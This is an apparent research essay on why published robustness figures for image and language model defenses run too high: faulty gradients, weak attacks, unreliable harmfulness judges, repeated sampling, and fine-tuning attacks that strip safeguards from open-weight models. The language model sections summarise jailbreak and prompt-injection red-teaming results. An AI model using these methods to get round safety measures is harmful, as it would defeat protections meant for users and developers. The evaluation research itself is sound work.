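Some large drops in reported robustness have nothing to do with the choice of attack. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper on Sabre, the defense whose developers had excluded random noise from their threat model. Sabre filters each image before classifying it. According to the paper, attacks on Sabre on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense.

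Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed to results that no correct evaluation could produce. One was more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing (about 10%). In another test, the model scored higher under attack (94%) than on unaltered inputs (83%).

The cause was one line of evaluation code, which wrapped the filter in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a substitution meant for filters without a usable gradient. PGD could have used this filter's true gradient, but instead it computed gradients as if the filter left the image unchanged. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* reports that when Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% with the original seven steps and to 0% with 100, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at the original epsilon.

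The developers released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one. The second version rounded pixel values with a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The third used rounding with a zero gradient, and accuracy fell to 0% once the attack skipped the rounding while searching. The fourth dropped the rounding, and reversing the direction of PGD's steps cut accuracy to 4%. According to Carlini, the developers first said the rounding was necessary and had been accidentally left out of the released code, then said the version without it matched their original experiments.

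The wrapper was a bug, not a researcher degree of freedom, because nobody would defend replacing a good gradient with a bad one. But the developers did choose how to respond to implausible results. They argued that accuracy rose under attack because the defense removes noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that, if so, submitting the unaltered input would be a stronger attack than any in the paper.

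### Purification with random noise

Faulty gradients also inflated the results of a much larger family of defenses built on diffusion models. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in small steps. These defenses add random noise to an incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, run the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classify the result. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version.

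A gradient-based attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through every denoising step, and storing all the steps can take more memory than a computer has. DiffPure's developers avoided this with the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver. They also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It did less damage than AutoAttack, so they concluded that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking.

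Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a shortened denoising process. It removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255, PGD then lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%. AutoAttack with the same gradients left it at 63.6%, so an author who ran only that standard suite would have reported a figure 17 points too high. Two other groups reached nearly the same result. *DiffAttack* (2023) cut DiffPure's originally published 70.6% to 46.9%, and *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.8% with full gradients.

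*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) found more errors in the gradient code that earlier studies had used. One, a rounding mismatch in the timing of the denoising steps, produced an error as large as the gradient itself on the single image used to measure it. The paper also objected that most earlier studies had purified each finished adversarial image only once, although the result changes with the random noise.

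With one purification per image and corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48.1% for DiffPure, against 62.1% in an earlier study. This is no lower than Lee and Kim's result, but Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps. They then tested ten purified copies of each image and scored the results in two ways. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

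| Gradient used by the attack | Broken if any of ten copies is misclassified | Broken if the majority vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate, as if purification changed nothing | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| Exact | 17.2% | 39.5% |

Within each column, only the gradient differs, and changing it moves the reported number by 16 points under one rule and 33 under the other. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the approximation is so weak here because diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images. It works fairly well against simple filters such as JPEG compression, which barely change an image.

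The scoring rule matters as much as the gradient. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had argued that a single test understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Counting any error among ten copies fits that attacker, but it also picks up the defense's own random errors, so the drop from the earlier 62.1% to 17.2% isn't due to the attack alone. A fairer comparison for the 17.2% is the 36.9% that *DiffHammer* reported under the any-error rule, although its re-evaluation of other people's defenses had itself used faulty gradients. The majority vote measures a defense that needs more computation, because the operator must purify every image ten times.

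The most extreme case in *DiffBreak* is MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates a new image from noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its paper reported 92.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The gradient reaches the input only through second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default, so the original attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. With those derivatives restored, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote among 128 copies and 2.7% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure. Accuracy fell 67 points even under the more lenient majority vote, so the scoring rule cannot explain most of the drop.

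Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that smoothly changes many neighboring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) later ran this attack on two standard purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. Neither result refutes a claim about changes of at most 8/255, because this attack has a different limit.

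Giving an attack more computation can lower one purifier's accuracy more than another's. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents act on. To check the main attack, the researchers extended it to 180 steps and added a restart, using 20 pages. One purifier's accuracy fell by 2.5 points and another's by 15 (uncertainty range 2.5 to 30). Rescoring the purifiers with 32 fresh random draws changed their results by at most 2.6 points. An author who had checked only the first purifier might reasonably have concluded that the shorter attack was strong enough for both.

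### Which defenses get a second test

None of these re-tests used a random sample of defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues did not pick their thirteen at random either. Croce and Hein came closest to a broad survey, but several authors did not answer their requests or could not supply a model or code. If weak evaluations are more common among those authors, the 13 of 49 models that fell by more than 10 points understate the problem.

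Studies of a single defense probably err in the other direction, overstating how far reported figures typically fall. Researchers tend to attack a defense because it is prominent or because its figures look wrong, as Sabre's did, and a failed attack is harder to publish than a successful one. A few people also do much of the work. Carlini alone counts more than 30 published defenses that he has broken. The large falls in these studies show how wrong a published figure can be, but readers can't use them to estimate how likely another figure is to be wrong.

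## Do defenses for language models leave the same freedom?

Defenses for language models leave their authors all the choices that image defenses do, and several more. Most of these defenses address either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, such as one for help making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user's wishes. Attacks on language models usually have no limit comparable to epsilon, and someone has to decide whether each reply counts as a success for the attacker.

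### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers now test language model defenses less rigorously than they tested image defenses a decade ago. Defense authors typically reuse a fixed list of attack texts that worked on other models, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense.

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defenses that cover a wide range of techniques and re-tested them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the new rates were above 90%. For each defense, the researchers used whatever they thought most likely to work, choosing from gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning (which trains a language model to write better attacks), an automated search that repeatedly revises promising attempts, and human attackers. The table gives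 the results of the automated attacks.

| Defense | Approach | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted text | AgentDojo | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add an optimized safety prompt | HarmBench | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train against attacks | HarmBench | 100% |
| StruQ | Train against attacks | Alpaca | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train against attacks | AgentDojo | 96% |
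| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | AgentDojo | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter the text with a separate detector | AgentDojo | 71% |
| MELON | Run the model twice and compare its actions | AgentDojo | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Check whether the input disrupts a hidden task | OpenPromptInject | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

For comparison, the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

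Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to compare the defenses. No common test exists, so they mostly used the test from each defense's original paper. The 71% attack success rate against PIGuard is for hidden instructions to an agent, while the 100% rate against Circuit Breakers is for harmful requests from a user. A better attack might also exist that would raise PIGuard's rate. Choosing a different attack for each defense is a fair way to check each claim of robustness, though a poor way to rank the defenses.

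The old and new rates also reflect very different amounts of effort. The reinforcement learning attack made 160 attempts on each target, in 32 runs of five, whereas replaying a fixed list involves no search. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so part of the rise comes from repeated attempts rather than from knowledge of the defense.

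People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes and beat all 40 challenges in the contest. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% is weak evidence of what one person could do.

### The requests and the setup

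A jailbreak test starts with a set of harmful requests. Commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Authors often test on a smaller selection, sometimes as few as 40, and many don't explain how they chose it. At a measured success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58% with 150 requests and from about 35% to 65% with 40.

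Samples are this small partly because attacks take so much computation. At its default settings, the widely used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attack runs the model 256,000 times for each request. However, Beyer and colleagues point out that using a different selection of requests in each paper increases the total computation, because anyone who wants a fair comparison must rerun the older methods. They also found that a model trained to resist attacks on requests from one set looks more robust when it is tested on the same or similar requests.

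Some requests in these sets are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests written for an earlier study to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and would not violate it in two. A model that answers such requests looks unsafe on this test, and a defense can improve its score by refusing them.

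Seemingly minor technical choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with several setups that a careful researcher might use. These differed in the conversation template, the characters the attack could use and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, which gives the model its general instructions, reduced it to 47%.

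### Who decides what counts as harmful

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. If the true attack success rate is α, and the judge flags a fraction T of the harmful replies and a fraction F of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make equally safe systems look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each system truly succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. An unreliable judge can therefore make a model look more or less robust than it is, whereas a weak attack can only make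 it look more robust.

A defense can change how well the judge works. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A defense that changes how a model writes could therefore lower attacks' measured success rate without making the model any safer. The length of replies, which the person running the test can cap, may have a similar effect. The paper that introduced HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, found that measured success falls as replies get longer, and Chouldechova and colleagues consider judge error a plausible cause.

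*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the largest comparison of automated judges with human raters among these studies. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and ran five attacks on four open-weight models. They used one automated judge to find replies that looked harmful, then had people rate 6,642 of those replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked. The researchers checked 90 of the ratings and agreed with 95% of them.

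They then tested four other judges on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. When the attacker just asked the harmful question, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies correctly and 58% of those from a larger model, Gemma 27B. The average accuracy of all the judges was in the fifties, and it rose only to 70% when the researchers kept just the 41 requests that judges handled best. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

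These errors could reverse the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful. Every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag a harmless reply.

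The near-chance accuracy applies only to replies that one judge had already flagged. Most attempts produce plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all replies is probably much higher. The design also can't measure how many harmful replies the first judge missed. According to the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, but the paper swaps the corresponding percentages. If the counts are right, about 78% of the first judge's flags in this sample were wrong.

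### How many tries, and how to count them

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same harmful request can fail on one try and succeed on the next. An author can report the share of replies that are harmful, or the share of requests that produce at least one harmful reply in a given number of tries. Both figures are called the "attack success rate."

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison that measured success differently for each attack. The paper introducing Generation Exploitation reported that the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. GCG had only one reply per request, from the last of its 500 steps.

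If a request works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 50 tries | At least one success in 392 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison that would also give GCG 392 chances, using the attack texts from 392 of its 500 steps. Both counting rules can be valid. The single-reply rate describes a user who asks once, while the best-of-392 rate describes someone who can keep asking and recognize a useful answer. Researchers proposing a new attack have a reason to prefer the best-of-392 rate, and those proposing a defense have a reason to prefer the single-reply rate.

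The effect of repeated tries depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeating a request normally produces the same reply. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one successful reply rose with temperature.

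For example, suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% after both one try and 49. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the single-try rate is again 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. Raising the temperature moved the models toward the second pattern by giving a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none.

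Repeating a request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the earlier study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0. They counted a request as successful if any reply was judged successful, and 83% were. The earlier study had reported 31% for one unaltered try, 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% is not a precise measure of danger. Even so, an author who reports success over many tries needs to include plain repetition as a baseline.

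### Safeguards that attackers can retrain

Anyone can retrain, or fine-tune, an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Some researchers have built safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. To test such a safeguard, its author has to choose the attacker's training data, learning rate (the size of each training step), software and random seed, which determines the order of the examples.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested two of these safeguards within the attack limits set by their developers. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the same attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most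 successful run made the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard. The published figures fell within the range of the five runs, so the original result was reproducible but happened to be favorable.

The second safeguard, TAR, aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Its developers measured this with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. They had reported that, of the attacks Qi and colleagues later repeated, two failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score before TAR. Taking the best of five is reasonable because an attacker can train several copies and keep the one that works.

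Other small changes also affected the results. Attacks on both safeguards succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the developers' own. A slightly different learning rate schedule made an unreliable attack on TAR work consistently. An earlier version of TAR failed without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% with the usual question format but more than 45% when the researchers used the model's normal chat format and read the answers from its full replies.

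TAR's developers had tested 28 attacks, but 20 of them were variations of one method on the same data. Two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, and these largely broke the safeguard. The paper's main table gave the average over all 28. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is then 27.5%, although an attacker who can choose the method gets 60%. The developers disclosed the LoRA results, so the problem was how they summarized them.

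Later studies found similar weaknesses. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a safeguard called SEAM with attacks that required no fine-tuning. On one set of requests, their success rate against SEAM was 4% with one random attack setting and 73% when success with any of 96 settings counted. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for effective settings, running 40 trials for each attack on each model. They tested 21 open-weight models, five with added defenses. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

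Hossain and colleagues also had to decide which attacks to count in this search. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, some attacks produced models that complied with harmful requests but had lost most of their abilities. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

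Hossain and colleagues also tried to give defenses a better chance by tuning one, called Booster, against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. On one model, Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still at least 0.82. Booster may therefore help against accidental or halfhearted tampering, but the 0.07 doesn't measure how well it resists a determined attacker. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Papers on these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best defenses withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked them.

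## Is choosing a weak attack a form of p-hacking?

An author can overstate a defense's robustness by running a strong attack and leaving out the result, which is close to what most people mean by p-hacking. Never running a strong attack can also overstate robustness, but it looks more like poor or hurried work. Less obviously, an author may keep changing the defense until the chosen attack fails, and end up with a version that defeats that attack without being robust. Defense papers seldom involve p-values, so the comparison with p-hacking depends on whether results influence which test, or which version of the defense, an author reports.

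### The case for the comparison

Researchers test their own defenses, and they can justify many different attack settings, just as psychologists can justify many different cutoffs for reaction times. If the result is favorable, readers can't tell from the paper whether the researchers chose the settings before or after seeing it.

A single setting can determine whether a defense has a statistically significant effect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a safety filter for a language model. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the guardrail had a significant benefit in either three of four test conditions or none, depending only on which text filled one of its internal slots. This setting controls what the guardrail can read during the test, so a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem.

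The decision to stop testing also depends on the result. Suppose an author attacks a new defense with 20 steps of PGD. If robust accuracy is 15%, the author looks for the weakness and changes the defense. If it is 55%, the author starts writing the paper, although a badly tuned attack could produce the same number. This fits Gelman and Loken's idea of forking paths, because even if the author runs only one attack on each version, a different score would have changed what the author did next.

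Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report all attack settings and how they chose them, but a paper can do this for every attack it includes and still omit the ones its author tried and dropped. Tramèr and colleagues observe a similar omission in papers that break defenses, which typically show only the final, successful attack, so readers don't learn how its designers found it or what else they tried. They suspect that this is partly why defense authors copy old adaptive attacks instead of designing new ones.

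Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine a reported result. Two of them, undertuning baselines and choosing test subsets after the fact, resemble choosing a weak attack. Barely tuning the attack makes a defense look better, as does barely tuning the defenses it is compared with. One paper can have both a weak attack and a weak baseline. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* points out that Sabre's evaluation, besides using a faulty attack, made adversarial training look far weaker than it is. The error in that comparison seems to have been an implementation mistake, which shows how hard it is to infer from a favorable result that researchers selected for it.

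### Selecting the defense instead of the attack

An author can report every attack honestly and still publish an inflated robustness score because of how the defense was developed. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a general form of this problem, in which researchers test various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. They compare it to HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Researchers who choose among versions of a defense this way can end up favoring those that exploit a weakness in the test.

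Suppose an author builds twenty versions of a defense, each with a true robust accuracy of 40%, and tests them all with the same PGD attack. Nineteen score about 40%, though sampling error on 1,000 test images might lift the luckiest to 43%. The last version happens to mask its gradients, so PGD misses many adversarial examples and it scores 70%. The author keeps that one. The score of a version picked at random would overstate robustness by 1.5 points on average, but the highest score overstates it by 30. If one of the other versions had a true accuracy of 45%, the author would have discarded it.

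Trying more versions of a defense makes it more likely that at least one masks its gradients. If each version independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of twenty does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At a 1% chance per version, it is still 18%. The same calculation gives the chance of at least one false positive in twenty independent significance tests.

Testing the winner on new images would not help. New images correct for luck with particular images, but here the problem is the attack, which would give about 70% again. The author needs an attack that was not used to choose the version and that can get around the masking. A slightly different gradient attack would probably fail in the same way.

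Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, provide a formal description of the problem. They define a model's adversarial risk, L, as its average loss when each image has undergone the worst allowed change. The substitute that researchers measure, L̂, is the average loss on whatever images a particular attack finds. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − L̂, the model's obscurity to that attack. In terms of accuracy:

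measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + obscurity

In the example, the winning version's 70% consists of 40 points of robustness and 30 of obscurity. An author who picks the version with the highest score rewards both equally. If the versions differ more in obscurity than in robustness, the author mostly selects for obscurity. Uesato and colleagues warn that defenses may end up optimized for the substitute rather than the true risk.

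To see how large the difference could be, they tested five published approaches. Before attacking, they judged from each design whether the original evaluation would have found any adversarial examples that existed. They expected high obscurity in every approach except adversarial training. The table shows their reproduction of each original test and the result of their attack. Epsilon was 8 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, on a scale of 0 to 255.

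| Defense | Original type of attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves an image toward more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | No lower |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36% | Below 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet) | 75% | 0% |

They attacked adversarial training with SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss by comparing pairs of points on opposite sides of the current image. For only 0.2% of images, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed. Their predictions were right in all five cases, which suggests that a careful reader can often predict obscurity from a defense's design alone.

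The denoiser had fairly won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they faced. But its developers had based their white-box test on adversarial images made for the undefended network. When Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to zero. The results show that published scores can come almost entirely from obscurity, but not how that obscurity arose, because Uesato and colleagues attacked finished defenses and had no record of the versions the developers had discarded.

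### A real case of the wrong version scoring higher

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) comes closer to detecting this kind of selection. In it, Li, Liang and colleagues used TRADES, the variant of adversarial training discussed earlier, to train networks on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Gradient masking occurred in some runs but not in others, even though only the random seed differed.

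| Run | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| With masked gradients | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% |

A researcher who compared these runs on unaltered images and under PGD would prefer the masked run on both measures, although it is about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone cut the masked run's accuracy to 12.2%. An attack that uses only output scores should not beat a white-box attack by 16 points, so this gap is a strong sign of masking.

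Masking was also common under some reasonable settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of settings and flagged those whose accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At the settings used for the table above, they flagged seven of ten. They flagged all ten when they halved the batch size (the number of images the network processes before each update), and none when they doubled either the batch size or the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. An author who tuned these settings using PGD, as is usual, could easily move into the range where masking occurs.

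This can happen without anyone choosing between versions. TRADES trains a network to give similar outputs for an ordinary image and an attacked copy. During some unstable periods, the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the ordinary ones, which should not happen if the attack is working. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the attack used in training. Before any researcher looked at a score, the training algorithm had optimized against the substitute, as Uesato and colleagues feared.

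Neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best, can add another round of selection. *A³D* (2022) notes that searches for robust designs often rank them by accuracy under FGSM or PGD and may therefore choose designs that are not robust enough. Its experiments suggest that stronger attacks rank the designs more accurately.

These cases show that development can select for masked gradients. The pair of TRADES runs shows that the wrong version can win the comparison, and the counts show that such versions are not rare under certain settings. Neither shows how many published defenses came from comparing versions in this way.

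### Difficulty, reviewers and incentives

The rival explanation is that most authors select nothing. They run the attacks they know, make mistakes or run out of time, and sincerely believe the result. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay written after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen more defenses, gives three causes of bad evaluations:

- Attacking a defense properly is difficult, especially for machine learning researchers who are not used to thinking like attackers.
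- There are too few qualified reviewers. Each of the main machine learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers, so some went to people who could not judge the evaluation.
- Authors gain nothing from a thorough attack. Someone who has spent six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that conferences are unlikely to accept.

Carlini doubts that anyone deliberately does a bad evaluation to get a paper accepted. He thinks authors have limited time and find it hard to spend much of it on attacks that nobody requires and that can only hurt the paper.

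However, the lack of incentive can also lead to p-hacking. An author who never considers a stronger attack has made an omission, but one who sees a good score and then decides not to risk a stronger attack has used the result to choose the test. Both would publish the same paper, and both might truthfully say that they ran out of time.

Reviewers can also create a selection effect, even if no author does. Carlini complains that a defense seems to get accepted only if it claims to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Suppose 75 authors each build one defense, run one standard attack and submit whatever they find. If reviewers favor the highest scores, they will disproportionately accept defenses whose robustness the attack overestimated. Psychologists call this publication bias, and it would make published results look cherry-picked even if every author had tested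 only once.

### Thirteen broken defenses

The best evidence for comparing these explanations comes from the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. Almost no defenses had adaptive testing in 2017, a third had it in 2018, and all but three of the thirteen had it, according to Carlini. The team kept every defense they had initially selected, so they did not drop any that held up.

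If authors had only been neglecting to attack their own defenses, more adaptive testing should have led to some defenses that survived. Lack of skill remains a good explanation, because trying an adaptive attack is much easier than finding one that works. Selection during development would also explain the failures. Authors who routinely test against a known attack keep the versions that pass, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. In Carlini's view, all of the papers' defenses merely made gradient descent fail. Their authors knew about this danger but missed it, and he was most worried that they had argued at length that they had avoided it.

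The individual cases are more informative than the total. One defense, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, uses a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues thought its authors "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. The original attack mistakenly tried to raise the score of any detector for a wrong class, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the model predicts. With a corrected attack, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for one form of the defense and from 55% to 37% for another. This mistake does not look like the result of selecting a weak attack, since even experienced attackers found it only on a closer look.

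*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposes another defense, which flags an image as adversarial partly by counting how many attack steps it takes to change the model's answer. The paper uses its own version of PGD, which leaves out the usual step of taking the gradient's sign. This weakened the test, but the defense itself uses the same code, and Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made the defense more effective. Someone choosing settings to make the defense look good would have had no reason to choose this one.

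Other authors published results unfavorable to their own defenses. The paper on Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defense and about 57% against an adaptive one. The adaptive attack averaged several adversarial images, each produced by an ineffective attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the whole blending process, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same model without the defense. The original authors had disclosed their lower figure, but it came from a poorly designed attack.

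Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to disagree in their less likely answers, looks more suspicious. Its paper reported 48.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ epsilon of 0.01, using attacks of only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repetitions lowered it to 7%. A different attack, repeated a few times on the remaining images, brought it to zero. The original evaluation included several attacks, but three were nearly identical. Changing a step size takes little skill, so lack of expertise is a weaker excuse here. But nothing shows that the authors had tried a larger step and seen the lower accuracy.

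A conference reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues asked how many of the thirteen defenses really needed a carefully designed attack, given that retuned PGD had broken so many. Another reviewer wrote that defense authors "may intentionally or unintentionally neglect strong adaptive attacks", but did not say which was more common.

Every defense had code that was public or available on request, and in twelve of the thirteen cases, the authors confirmed that the new attacks worked. This openness suggests good faith and makes deliberate concealment less likely. It is little evidence against unconscious selection, though, since psychologists who follow forking paths also act in good faith. The thirteen cases look more like mistakes and shallow testing than hidden results, but they can't rule out selection during development, because Tramèr and colleagues saw only the version of each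 defense that its authors chose to publish.

### Records that would separate selection from weak effort

The missing evidence is a complete history of each project, which would let us distinguish selection from weak effort. It would include every version of the defense, every attack run on it, and the time and result of each run.

| Record | If results drove the choice | If authors simply tested too little |
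|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the final version | Some stronger attacks are missing from the paper | The paper includes the strongest attack anyone ran |
| Strong new attacks on all saved versions | The published version loses more accuracy than the discarded ones | Published and discarded versions lose about the same |
| Timing of attack runs | Work on the attack stops soon after a high score | Work stops at a planned point or a deadline, whatever the score |

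Re-attacking all the saved versions with a strong attack would be the most useful test, because an outsider could interpret the results without relying on anyone's memory or honesty, or knowing what the author intended. In the earlier example, the strong attack would cut the published version's accuracy from 70% to 40% and leave the nineteen discarded versions almost unchanged. If the author had used an attack that was equally weak against all twenty, every version's accuracy would fall by a similar amount.

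No one appears to have collected such histories for a group of published defenses, though many finished defenses are available. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can break defenses, started with 1,652 papers that seemed to concern defenses and narrowed them to 211 with public code and distinct ideas. Public code for a finished defense lets others attack it, but they would also need the discarded versions to detect selection.

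A survey would be easier to run. Bell and Kampman cite a 2012 survey in which 67% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to selective reporting, and they suggest that a similar study "could easily be conducted in machine learning." Asking defense authors whether they had ever left out an attack that worked would give a rough idea of how common deliberate omission is. The survey would miss authors who kept the best of twenty versions of their defense without learning why it scored so well.

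## Where does the comparison with p-hacking fail?

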